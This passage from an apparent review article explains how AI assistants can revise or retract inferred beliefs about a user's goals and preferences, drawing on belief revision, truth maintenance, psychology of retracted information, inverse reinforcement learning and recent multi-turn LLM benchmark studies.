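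Logicians have tried to avoid recovery while keeping K closed under logical consequence. One attempt, "severe withdrawal", links every pair of beliefs that are not logical truths, even unrelated ones, so that giving up at least one of the pair also removes the other. An assistant might have to forget where the user lives in order to drop a belief about the user's diet, which would clearly be over-retirement.

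A better solution is for the assistant to keep a *belief base*, a list of the beliefs it holds independently of its others. The assistant derives its other beliefs from this list and drops any that the list no longer supports. The "if" sentence about milk was never on the list, so it cannot bring the vegan belief back.

Two belief bases can produce the same beliefs now but different ones after a correction. One might contain "the user is vegetarian" and "the user wants leather-free shoes". The other might contain "the user is vegetarian" and "if the user is vegetarian, the user wants leather-free shoes". When the assistant removes "the user is vegetarian", the belief about shoes remains in the first base but no longer follows from the second. To handle the correction properly, the assistant needs to know why it believed the user wanted leather-free shoes.

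### Keeping track of reasons

A *truth maintenance system* records those reasons. Jon Doyle developed such systems in the late 1970s. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes the usual arrangement, in which one component draws inferences and the truth maintenance system records them. In Doyle's version, the system stores each conclusion with its *justifications*, the beliefs that directly led to it. A conclusion can have several justifications, and the system keeps it as long as one of them holds.

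Suppose the user has asked for vegetarian recipes and, separately, for leather-free shoes. The system might contain:

| Belief | Justification |
|---|---|
| The user asked for three vegetarian recipes | Observed |
| The recipes were for the user's own meals | Assumed |
| The user is vegetarian | The recipe request and the assumption together |
| The user wants to avoid steakhouses | The user is vegetarian |
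| The user prefers leather-free shoes | Either the user is vegetarian, or the user asked for leather-free shoes |

The user then says that the recipes were for a guest, and the system works through the consequences:

1. It withdraws the assumption that the recipes were for the user's own meals.
2. "The user is vegetarian" needed that assumption and has no other justification, so it falls.
3. "The user wants to avoid steakhouses" depended only on the diet, so it falls too.
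4. "The user prefers leather-free shoes" loses one justification but still has the user's request, so it stays.

The recipe request also stays on record, because the user did make it. If the assistant had deleted only "the user is vegetarian", it would have kept filtering out steakhouses, while deleting every belief connected with the diet would have lost a stated preference. If the user turns out to be vegetarian after all, the system can restore the conclusion about steakhouses, because its justification holds again.

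De Kleer's assumption-based version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would support it. An assistant could then compare what follows if the recipes were for the user with what follows if they were for a guest, without first adopting either assumption.

The system also has to reject circular support, such as the user's choice from a list it had already filtered to vegetarian restaurants. If that choice counted as a justification, the system could keep believing that the user wants vegetarian food even after the user has explained the original recipes.

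Truth maintenance has two important limits for an assistant. First, its justifications either hold or fail, whereas evidence about a user is usually a matter of degree. In the earlier example, three unrelated recipe requests gave a 63% chance that the user was vegetarian. If one of them turns out to have been for a guest, the other two still give about 35%. A system that required all three would drop the belief, and one that accepted any of them would keep it unchanged. Second, the system can follow only the connections it has recorded. In Chao and colleagues' example of the user who breaks a leg, an assistant is unlikely to have recorded "has two working legs" as a reason to believe that the user cycles to work. CUPMem and PACMI, two recent memory systems for language models, are counterparts of truth maintenance.

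### Removing a belief without replacing it

Many memory stores keep facts in fields such as "diet: vegetarian", which makes it easy to *overwrite* one value with another. This works when a user says "I eat meat now", which supplies the new value. But if the user says "those recipes were for a guest", the assistant should *retract* the old value and leave the field empty, because the remark removes the evidence that the user is vegetarian without providing evidence for another diet.

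Belief revision theory treats overwriting as a *replacement*, which removes a belief p and adds a belief q in one operation. Retraction is the special case in which q is true whatever the facts are, so the agent learns nothing from it. A store that can only write new values needs an explicit "unknown" value, or the assistant will have to invent one to replace the old value.

In the vegetarian example, filling the field with "eats meat" would probably be right, because 95% of the assistant's users are not vegetarian. But the stored guess would look the same as something the user said. If the user later asked for vegetarian recipes for themselves, the assistant might discount the request because it appeared to contradict a known fact. If the field were left empty, the assistant could start again from the 5% base rate of vegetarians among its users.

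The assistant has to use the recorded justifications to find dependent entries, such as "restaurants: no steakhouses", whether it overwrites the diet entry or retracts it.

### Mistakes and changes

When a belief turns out to be wrong, the assistant also has to decide what to record about the past. Katsuno and Mendelzon's *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) distinguishes *revision*, which incorporates new information about a world that has not changed, from *update*, which changes beliefs to match a world that has changed. It argues that the AGM postulates must be drastically modified to describe update.

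Aravanis (2021) traces the distinction to an example about a table. An agent knows there is either a book or a magazine on the table, but not both. If someone says there is a book on it, the agent can conclude there is no magazine. If someone says they have since put a book there, the magazine may be there too.

Confusing a correction about the past with a later change can lead an assistant to the opposite of the right answer about someone's diet. Suppose the assistant knows that exactly one of the user and their partner Sam was vegetarian when they placed an order together. "Sam was the vegetarian" means the user ate meat, but "Sam has become vegetarian since then" means the user was the vegetarian, and may still be.

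Katsuno and Mendelzon's solution is to attach a time to each belief. If the assistant recorded in March that the user was vegetarian, it should treat different remarks in July differently:

| What the user says in July | Diet in March | Diet in July |
|---|---|---|
| "I've started eating meat" | Vegetarian | Eats meat |
| "I've never been vegetarian" | Not vegetarian | Not vegetarian |
| "Those recipes were for a guest" | Unknown | Unknown |
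| "I eat meat" | Uncertain | Eats meat |

The first remark is an update, so the entry for March stays. The second and third are revisions, so the assistant has to remove the false inference from its account of both the past and the present. Otherwise it might tell the user in December that they "used to be vegetarian", or take the supposed change as a sign that their tastes are unstable. It can still keep a separate record that it believed this in March, which would help it find answers that relied on the mistake.

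### People and retracted information

People often keep using information after learning that it was wrong, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One group read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. A control group read only that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the first referred to the flammable materials more often when explaining the fire.

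Johnson and Seifert explain in *Memory and Discredited Information* that earlier researchers had treated this as an editing problem, in which people draw conclusions from the false information before the correction and then fail to find and change them all. If so, an immediate correction should help, because it leaves less time to draw conclusions. But in the 1994 experiments, people who read the correction at once made as many inferences from the false information as those who read it later. They seem to have drawn new conclusions from information they already knew was wrong, and tracing the old conclusions would not have prevented this.

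The false information persisted when it helped explain the fire, but not when the story mentioned it only incidentally. Giving participants another plausible cause reduced the false information's influence more than simply denying it. Later studies found the same, but *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) notes that an alternative often fails to remove the effect completely.

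The effect is probably smaller than the original experiment found. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated it with 44 French speakers, who divided points among possible answers to six questions. Those who had read the false information gave it 21.7 points out of 60 on average, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the original 1.52, and with so few participants the true figure could be much smaller or larger. Two earlier experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) found no difference between the groups, but their control group had also come across the false idea, because it had read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders was empty.

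Beliefs about a person are closer to an assistant's beliefs about its user, but the evidence on them is mixed. In three experiments reported in *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025), participants read 27 statements about a man called John, including a discreditable one, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. After this claim was retracted, it still affected participants' impressions of John in one experiment, but they fully discounted it in the other two. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that retracted claims may influence people for longer when they fit what people already believe. In an earlier study, for example, a mistaken psychiatric diagnosis continued to harm impressions of a patient after it was retracted.

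Psychologists disagree about why retracted claims continue to influence people. People may fail to recall the correction when they need it, or they may never have fully revised their understanding of what happened. To test the second explanation, Hey and colleagues asked 435 people to interpret a news report before and after a retraction. The more the retracted claim still shaped people's second interpretation, the more they agreed with the claim later. This supports the second explanation, but both measures partly reflect how much participants still believed the claim, so some correlation was likely whichever explanation is right.

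*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) found that retracted information had less influence when the correction explicitly reminded readers of the original claim. In the dinner example, this would favour a note such as "The user asked for vegetarian recipes for a guest; the earlier conclusion that the user is vegetarian was wrong" over just "not vegetarian".

These experiments were on people, and language models may respond differently. Even if they do, there is a reason to prefer the longer note. If the assistant deletes its conclusion but keeps the recipe requests unexplained, it can infer the same thing from them again. Once it records that the requests were for a guest, they are no longer evidence about the user's own diet.

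## Inferring goals from behaviour: theory and experiments with people and robots

How strongly a steakhouse booking suggests that someone isn't vegetarian depends on how vegetarians and other people choose restaurants. The earlier calculations assumed that vegetarians book steakhouses half as often as other people. Researchers in machine learning and robotics have tried to derive such figures from a general model of choice. They use the term *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) for working out what someone wants from how they behave. They represent what the person wants as a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how much the person wants it.

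In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified a basic problem they call degeneracy, in which many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, someone who always eats at the vegetarian café beside the office may be vegetarian, dislike walking or know the owner. Ng and Russell's algorithms pick a single reward function, preferring one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin, but they don't show how many other reward functions would also fit.

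Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate a probability for each possible reward function and update it with Bayes' rule. For this they need the likelihood of each action, and they use a noisy-choice model:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action under that goal) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over all available actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The value of an action includes what it leads to, so walking towards a café has value for someone who wants to eat there. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, this method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, even though the simulated agents acted imperfectly.

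### How much one contrary act counts

The number β measures how reliably people choose what is best for them. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always take the best option. It therefore determines how much an assistant should learn from one surprising act.

Suppose the user chooses between a vegetarian café and a steakhouse. The café is worth 2 units more than the steakhouse to a vegetarian, and the two are worth the same to everyone else. The assistant is 90% confident that the user is vegetarian, but the user picks the steakhouse.

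| β | Chance that a vegetarian picks the steakhouse | Belief after the user picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 83% |
| 1 | 12% | 68% |
| 2 | 2% | 24% |

In this example, a café visit is much weaker evidence that the user is vegetarian than a steakhouse meal is evidence against it. Other people pick the café half the time, so one visit can at most double the odds that the user is vegetarian. At a β of 2, one steakhouse meal cancels about five café visits. An assistant may drop a true belief after one steakhouse lunch with a client if it sets β too high, or keep a false belief for months if it sets β too low.

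### When the true goal is missing

Bayes' rule can only compare goals in the assistant's *hypothesis space*, the set of goals it can consider. Suppose a user with a bad knee chooses a restaurant four times, each time from a list of three, and always picks the only one without stairs. The assistant considers only that the user might be vegetarian, short of money or in a hurry. It calculates that the four choices together have a probability of 0.010 if the user is vegetarian and 0.001 under each of the other two explanations.

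If the three explanations were equally likely beforehand, the assistant divides each likelihood by their total, 0.012, and concludes that the user is vegetarian with a probability of 83%. But someone choosing at random would make those four choices with a probability of 1/81, or about 0.012, so the vegetarian explanation predicts them less well than random choice does. After four more choices with the same likelihoods, the assistant's confidence rises to 98%, even though the explanation still predicts the choices less well than random choice.

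One protection is to add a fourth candidate, "none of these", under which the user's choices look random. If all four candidates start equally likely, then after the first four choices "none of these" has a probability of 51% and "vegetarian" has 41%. The assistant still has no information about the stairs, but it has much less reason to hide the steakhouses.

### Corrections that no candidate explains

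Robots can make the same mistake when people correct them by hand. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, give the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm to keep it farther from her body. The robot's hypothesis space includes distance from the table but not distance from people. Her push happens to move the arm down a little, so the robot infers that she wants it closer to the table.

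Bobu and colleagues' remedy rests on the idea that people don't waste effort. If she had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it straight down. The robot therefore calculates the smallest push that would have produced the same change in height, and compares it with the push she actually gave:

estimated β = k / [2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the smallest push)]

Effort here is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary. A push straight down gives a high β, which suggests that the correction was about height, while a mostly sideways push gives a low β, which suggests that she meant something else. The robot uses β to estimate the probability that the correction concerned something it has a model of, and it learns less when that probability is lower. If the probability is zero, it learns nothing from the correction.

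To test the estimate, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a robot arm carrying a cup by adjusting the arm's distance from the table or from themselves, or the angle of the cup. They calculated what β would have been if the robot's model had included only some of these features. It was significantly higher for corrections to included features than for corrections to missing ones, where it was near zero. Corrections to missing features still changed the included ones enough to mislead a robot that learned from every push.

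In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot that was carrying a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot's hypothesis space left out the feature they were correcting, the cautious method brought its behaviour significantly closer to what they wanted than ordinary learning did (p = 0.001). When the space included the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method, though they rated the two methods about equally on completing the task and understanding what they wanted.

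With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest drawback of cautious learning. Such a drawback is plausible because β varied widely even among corrections to features the robot knew about. A clumsy push meant to correct height can look like a push about something else, and the robot will then ignore a correction it should have accepted.

The method also preserves the robot's existing beliefs. That is right if they were sound, but a correction that fits no candidate may be a sign that the beliefs themselves came from too short a list. In the stairs example, adding "none of these" halved the probability that the user was vegetarian. An assistant that learned nothing from puzzling choices would have kept its existing beliefs, when it would do better to ask the user.

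### Wrong models of the user

Even when the user's true goal is among those an assistant considers, the assistant can misinterpret the user's choices, for instance because it is wrong about which options the user had. Suppose a café sells only salad and a mushroom burger, and the user takes the burger because it is the nearest thing to meat. An assistant that thinks the café also sells beef burgers will count the choice as evidence that the user avoids meat. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) classified such mistakes in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* and found that some do no harm on average, while others lead a robot to believe the opposite of what it should.

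People may also act differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. A vegetarian who wants to teach the assistant might pick a strictly vegan restaurant, while one who just wants lunch might pick an ordinary place with a good lentil curry. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which kind of behaviour a robot should assume when it doesn't know. They proved that, when the person and the robot have the same aim, assuming that the person is not teaching is more robust to error. An assistant that expected teaching could take the lentil curry as a sign that the user is not vegetarian, because it would expect a vegetarian to make a clearer choice.

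What people do can depend on what they think the machine already knows. A user who assumes that the assistant remembers their diet, for example, has no reason to mention it again. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) models a person and a robot working together, where the person's best strategy depends on the robot's current belief. The robot therefore needs a model of the person's whole strategy to interpret any one act. In the paper's model, the person can calculate what the robot believes, which users of chat assistants often can't do.

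Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically which errors about people matter when inferring their goals. Even with a wrong β, the noisy-choice model identifies the best course of action as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. But it is not robust to errors about how much the person cares about the future or what their actions lead to. These results assume that the observer knows the person's behaviour completely. When the observer has seen only one lunch, the value of β makes a great difference, as the table above shows.

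Finally, users may not yet know what they want. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is already pursuing a fixed reward and is not exploring. Someone who tries three vegetarian restaurants in January to find out whether the diet suits them breaks that assumption. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan et al., 2019) studies a robot that helps a person choose among options with unknown payoffs. The robot observes the person's choices but not how well they turned out. People who did better alone did not necessarily do better with the robot's help, because some ways of choosing reveal more about the payoffs than others. This implies that an assistant should give early choices less weight than later ones, and that filtering the list in January could prevent the user from finding out whether the diet suits them.

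### Goals that change

Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person's way of acting stays the same over time. The order of the evidence then makes no difference, so ten vegetarian meals followed by ten steakhouse meals lead to the same conclusion as if the two had alternated.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, tested whether people reason this way. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was when the animation paused. The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of four models. The first assumed a fixed goal, and the second allowed the goal to change after any step with a set probability (a hazard rate per step instead of per month). The third allowed for a stop on the way to a final goal, and the fourth used only the most recent move.

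The researchers asked a second group to judge in hindsight which goal the dot had been pursuing earlier, and a third group to predict its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Current goal (16 people) | Earlier goal, in hindsight (16 people) | New route (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
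| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Stops on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The most instructive cases don't show up in the averages for the current goal. In some mazes, the dot went round a wall even though a gap in the wall gave a shorter route to goal B. At the next stage, its moves fitted goals A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely because they remembered the detour. The model that used only the latest move left out this useful evidence and rated the two about the same. If the dot then stepped clearly towards B, people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still wrongly favoured A.

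The fixed-goal model's best fit to people's ratings also came at a β of 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the changing-goal model. It couldn't represent a change of mind, so it could account for the dot's turns only as carelessness. An assistant with the same limitation might dismiss a user's first month of steakhouse meals as lapses.

The changing-goal model had a different problem in the third experiment, where some dots repeatedly made the same detour on their way to the goal. People concluded that these dots wanted to visit that spot, and expected them to do so from a new starting point. The model treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal and predicted more such changes. An assistant could likewise infer that a vegetarian who has a monthly steakhouse dinner with a client keeps abandoning and resuming the diet, when the better explanation is a lasting diet with a regular exception.

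These experiments show how people infer goals, which isn't necessarily how a machine should. In the first two, the researchers also marked every possible goal on the screen, so participants never had to infer one that wasn't shown.

### Goals that end

Users often give up a goal without adopting an obvious replacement. Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, addressed this problem for software that infers people's plans from their actions. In a patent application from the same year, they explain that a program that never recognizes abandonment accumulates open plans that nobody intends to finish, and considering them all slows it down. Handling abandonment exactly also takes a lot of computation, because a person with n open goals might drop any combination of them after each action. The program would then have to consider 2^n possibilities, or 1,024 for ten goals.

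Their shortcut estimates how surprising recent actions would be if the person still had the goal. At each step, the program lists the actions that would advance any of the person's open plans. If m of the N actions would serve the goal in question, and the person is equally likely to take any of them, the chance that the next action serves something else is 1 − m/N. The program multiplies these chances over all the actions since the person last worked on the goal. When the product falls below a threshold, it drops the goal.

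Suppose a user has been planning Saturday's dinner and filling in a tax return. If the user is still planning the dinner and half the likely next steps concern it, the probability of five tax questions in a row is only 3%. If only one likely step in ten concerns the dinner, it takes 29 such questions for the probability to fall below 5%. Calculating this probability is a more useful way to interpret silence about the dinner than using a timer, because silence then counts only when the user had occasion to mention the dinner.

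The threshold can still mislead because it leaves out how likely the user was to abandon the goal in the first place. If the assistant was 99% sure the dinner was still on, five tax questions lower that only to 76%, even if someone who had cancelled would never mention the dinner again. A program with a 5% threshold would drop the goal anyway. Geib and Goldman were partly concerned with detecting hostile users of critical computer systems, who might lie if asked about their plans, but a chat assistant can usually ask the user.

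When a goal changes partway through a task, some of the work already done may still be useful. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, describe a kitchen robot that keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to one recipe. When a new action fits none of these subsets, the robot concludes that the recipe has changed. It then looks for past actions that would also fit a new recipe, starting with the most widely useful ones. Chopped fruit, for example, can go into a parfait as well as a smoothie.

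The robot also acts in ways that make the new goal easier to identify. It does steps that many recipes share and leaves the more revealing ones to the person. Similarly, an assistant helping with a dinner could order the bread and wine and let the user choose the main course.

Ghose and colleagues simulated 870 switches between pairs of 30 recipes. Their method identified the new goal sooner than the three methods they compared it with, including one designed for changing goals, and it still did better when the simulated cook made a mistake in 10% of steps. They also tested it on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. When the cook put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, the robot quickly recognized the switch from a smoothie to a parfait, while the rival method had trouble recognizing it until the final step. That demonstration involved one person and one switch.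 The robot also needs a complete list of recipes, so it would misinterpret a cook who switched to an unlisted one.

### Goals in ordinary language

A chat assistant can't work from a complete list of everything its users might want. *Assistance games* are models in which a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows. In most versions, the designer specifies the possible goals in advance. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a set of goals in ordinary language that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. In the paper's example, "buy cake ingredients" becomes "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", the user adds "don't buy dairy", and each item stops being a goal once it is in the cart.

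The GOOD system uses a language model to propose sets of goals after each round of dialogue, remove unlikely or irrelevant ones and rank the rest. In one version, the model compares pairs of candidate sets, and a clear result adds 2 to the winning set's wins and 2 to the losing set's losses. The system acts on a set when its estimated win rate is above 85% and the estimate is precise enough. Three clear wins and no losses are enough to meet this standard. The system removes a set when its losses reach 7.

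A goal can win comparisons against poor rivals and still be wrong, as in the bad knee example. GOOD partly guards against this by letting the language model judge both sets unlikely, which adds one loss to each. Seven such judgments would remove even the best candidate on the list. The safeguard depends on how readily the language model rejects both sets.

Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with an assistant that used the same language model and simply read the whole conversation. Human raters gave the shopping carts from GOOD's pairwise version an average of 75%, against 65% for the simpler assistant. For tasks in a simulated household, the scores were 63% and 44%. GOOD took longer. The study used two small language models from 2025, so a stronger model might gain less from a separate list of goals.

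The experiments provide little evidence about giving up a wrong goal. Other language models played the users, each with a fixed profile of preferences, such as a nut allergy or a love of lemon cake. The system had to discover those preferences during the conversation, but the users had no reason to change their minds. The researchers also did not test GOOD without its step for removing goals, so the improvement may have come entirely from listing and ranking goals.

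*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses assistance games to work out when an assistant should ask. It describes the user's intent in ordinary language and subtracts a penalty for the user's and the assistant's actions from the value of the result, much as the earlier calculation did for asking. The model assumes that the user has a single intent for the whole conversation. It can therefore represent an assistant that is unsure whether the user was ever vegetarian, but representing a user who stops being vegetarian halfway through would require a model more like Ma and colleagues'.

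### From robots to chat assistants

The math in these studies applies to chat assistants as much as to robots. Any program that only ranks candidate goals against each other can rank a bad one first, whether its scores come from a formula or a language model. Any program that assumes a person's goal is fixed has to treat a change of mind as noise.

The remedies are harder to apply to chat assistants. Bobu and colleagues could calculate the smallest push that would have lowered the arm, but nobody has an equally exact measure of the easiest way to phrase a request. An assistant would have to estimate how likely a user with each possible goal would be to write that message. The robots and the maze observers also saw every relevant action, whereas a chat assistant never sees most of its user's meals.

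Users can, however, tell a chat assistant which goals are missing from its list. A user who says "I'm not vegetarian, I just can't manage stairs" gives the assistant a goal that a robot might never learn from pushes alone.

Dropping a goal is also simpler for most of these robots than for a chat assistant. Once the goal's probability falls low enough, the robots plan for a different one. A chat assistant's earlier replies stay in the conversation and can make it return to the old goal.

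## Experiments on changed and misread goals within one conversation

An assistant's earlier replies can mislead it even when the user's goal never changes. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues gave language models the same tasks both all at once and in pieces spread over several messages. Later studies added users who change a detail, switch to another task, or suggest a change and then decide against it.

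### Tasks revealed in pieces

Laban and his co-authors took 600 instructions from existing tests of coding, maths, database queries and three other skills, and split each one into short pieces. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user mentions only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the assistant gave the right answer or the user had revealed every piece.

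The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they received a task in pieces. The wording of the pieces explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. The models mainly became less consistent, so the same model could solve a task in one conversation and fail it in the next. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). The good runs were only 16% worse than with the original task, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points.

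Much of the trouble arose because models often gave a complete answer before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and built later answers on that first attempt. These assumptions are inferred goals on a small scale. Models did not have the same trouble with translation, probably because they could translate each new passage without changing the earlier ones. A dinner menu is more like the snowball problem, because one late remark about a guest can change every course.

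The assistant's earlier replies hurt its performance even when the user repeated everything. On four of the six kinds of task, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 59% when users gave it the task in pieces. It scored 77% if the user restated all the pieces in a final message, and 91% if it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. Leaving the earlier exchange in place therefore lowered the score by about 14 points. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the assistant to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. That won't help much if the assistant has already saved its wrong guess to a memory store.

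The scores are out of date, since the best models in the study, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are several generations old. The simulation was also harder than real use in one way, because few people split a request into the smallest possible pieces, and easier in another, because the simulated users always supplied all the information, which real users may never do.

### Lost ability or misread requests

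Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offered a different explanation in February 2026. They argue that the models can still do the tasks but misread what the user wants. They divide the probability of a reply into two parts:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might want. P(reply | intent) reflects how well the model does a task it has understood, and P(intent | conversation) reflects how well it works out the task from the conversation. Liu and his co-authors think the second part fails. Developers train models to be helpful, which discourages them from asking endless questions, so a model guesses what an average user would want. It may then take the user's next message as acceptance of that guess.

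To test this, they added a second language model, called a mediator, that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. The mediator follows rules drawn from earlier failures. One rule tells it to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. GPT-5.2 scored over 90% with complete instructions, 48.5% when the instructions came in pieces, and 72.6% when they came in pieces and a mediator rewrote them. The mediator therefore recovered a little over half of the drop. The same model solved the tasks each time, so a loss of ability cannot explain that part of the drop.

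The experiment can't show why the model misread the request, because the mediator both interprets the user's words and removes the assistant's old replies. The list in the 2025 experiment removed the replies without interpreting anything, and the small model GPT-4o-mini scored 84% with it on these four kinds of task. The same model scored 74% with the mediator, although the two studies ordered the pieces differently. Much of the mediator's benefit may therefore come from removing the old replies.

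Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models cannot solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intent. That may be true after the first message, but these users have revealed all of that information by the last one. A memory system that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, which suggests that the model mostly had the facts but used them badly.

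Whichever explanation is right, the remedy works like a belief base that lists only what the user actually said.

### Changed details and changed tasks

In both studies, the user's goal stays the same while the assistant learns more about it. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also let the goal change. Their simulated users may reveal a detail late, such as being vegan, or revise one, such as changing a restaurant's location from New York to Brooklyn. They may also switch to a related task, such as booking a table after searching for a restaurant.

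The researchers start with a test problem that has a known answer and build the conversation backwards from it, inventing earlier details and tasks that the user later abandons. The last message always completes the original problem, so its answer key still applies. The table shows the percentage of problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved.

| What happens in the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
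|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user gives the whole task at once | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| The user reveals details late, twice | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| The user revises a detail, twice | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| The user switches task, twice | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revising a detail did little harm. GPT-5.5 scored 2 to 4 points lower on the first three kinds of task, and its gain on software repair was only two problems out of 50. A current assistant should therefore usually handle a plain correction such as "I'm not vegetarian, that was for a guest", at least when the correction affects only one requirement.

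Switching tasks did much more harm in maths and database queries. A user who moves from finding a restaurant to booking a table has finished searching but still wants the same city, so the assistant has to drop one part of the old request and keep another. It can fail by keeping too much or dropping too much, and the scores don't show which error occurred.

After each message in the maths conversations, Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. It answered correctly at least 96% of the time when the user had revealed or revised details, but only 89% of the time after one switch of task and 82% after two. The model had therefore often lost track of the goal before it tried to solve the problem, as Liu and colleagues' explanation predicts.

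Misreading was only part of the problem. In another test, the researchers restated the user's full current request in every message but left the old conversation in place. After two switches of task, this raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received the whole task at once. Restating the request therefore recovered two-thirds of the loss, but the rest remained even though the model no longer had to work out what the user wanted. This test separates the two explanations better than the mediator does, because it keeps the old replies in the conversation. However, it used only 100 problems, so the remaining loss amounts to five answers.

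When the conversations included all six changes, each of the nine models lost between 16% and 23% of its original maths score. Three of them, including GPT-5.1, scored zero on software repair. According to the paper, several agents used up the 100 actions they were allowed per message, and GPT-5.1 used most of its actions to look through files. Those zeros reflect how the models budget their work more than whether they know what the user wants.

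### Changes the user suggests and rejects

People also think aloud. A user planning Saturday's dinner might ask whether to make the whole menu vegetarian, then tell the assistant to leave it as it was. Chen, Chen and colleagues built the Intent-Eval benchmark to test how such remarks affect the final answer (*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, 2026). Its 414 tasks cover coding, maths, database queries and software tool use, and all are adapted from the 2025 experiment. As in that experiment, a simulated user reveals each task in pieces.

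For each task, the researchers chose one requirement and prepared four versions of the conversation. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, and the assistant has to work out the cost:

- *Never raised.* The user says nothing more about the number of bags, and the answer is $300.
- *Clarified.* The user asks how the number of bags enters the calculation and why it matters. The answer is still $300.
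- *Rejected.* The user suggests two bags, then says to ignore that. The answer is still $300.
- *Accepted.* The user suggests two bags and confirms the change. The answer becomes $150.

Compared with the uninterrupted conversation, the eight models' average accuracy fell by 4.43 percentage points when the user asked for clarification, 5.55 when the user accepted a change, and 8.06 when the user rejected one. The changed tasks were not much harder, since the models scored 90.9% on them when the user stated them in one message, compared with 91.7% on the originals. The drop after clarifying questions, which suggested no change, was more than half as large as the drop after a rejected suggestion.

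The rejected and accepted versions test the two errors an assistant can make. If it uses two bags after the user has rejected that number, it has dropped a stated requirement that still holds, an error called over-retirement. If it uses four after the user has accepted two, it has kept a requirement that no longer applies. Chen and her co-authors think both errors come from what they call "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, in which the model treats something as a current requirement because it appears in the conversation, whatever the user decided about it. This resembles people's continued use of retracted information in the warehouse fire experiments, except that nobody in these conversations ever presented the rejected value as true.

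To check this explanation, the researchers looked at tasks that a model solved in the uninterrupted conversation but failed after a suggestion. Across ten models, the rejected value appeared in 446 of 748 failures (60%) after a rejected suggestion, and the old value appeared in 201 of 649 failures (31%) after an accepted change. In one example, a user rejected a proposal to raise a worker's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task, and GPT-5.6 Luna calculated with $0.90 anyway. In another, a user changed the share of a paycheck spent on a car from 20% to 21%, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept 20%.

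This supports the diagnosis more strongly for rejected changes than for accepted ones, where most of the new errors did not contain the old value. The count would also include responses that mentioned the rejected value only to dismiss it, because an automatic check searched the whole response, including explanations and code comments. The paper does not compare these rates with how often the same values appear in correct answers.

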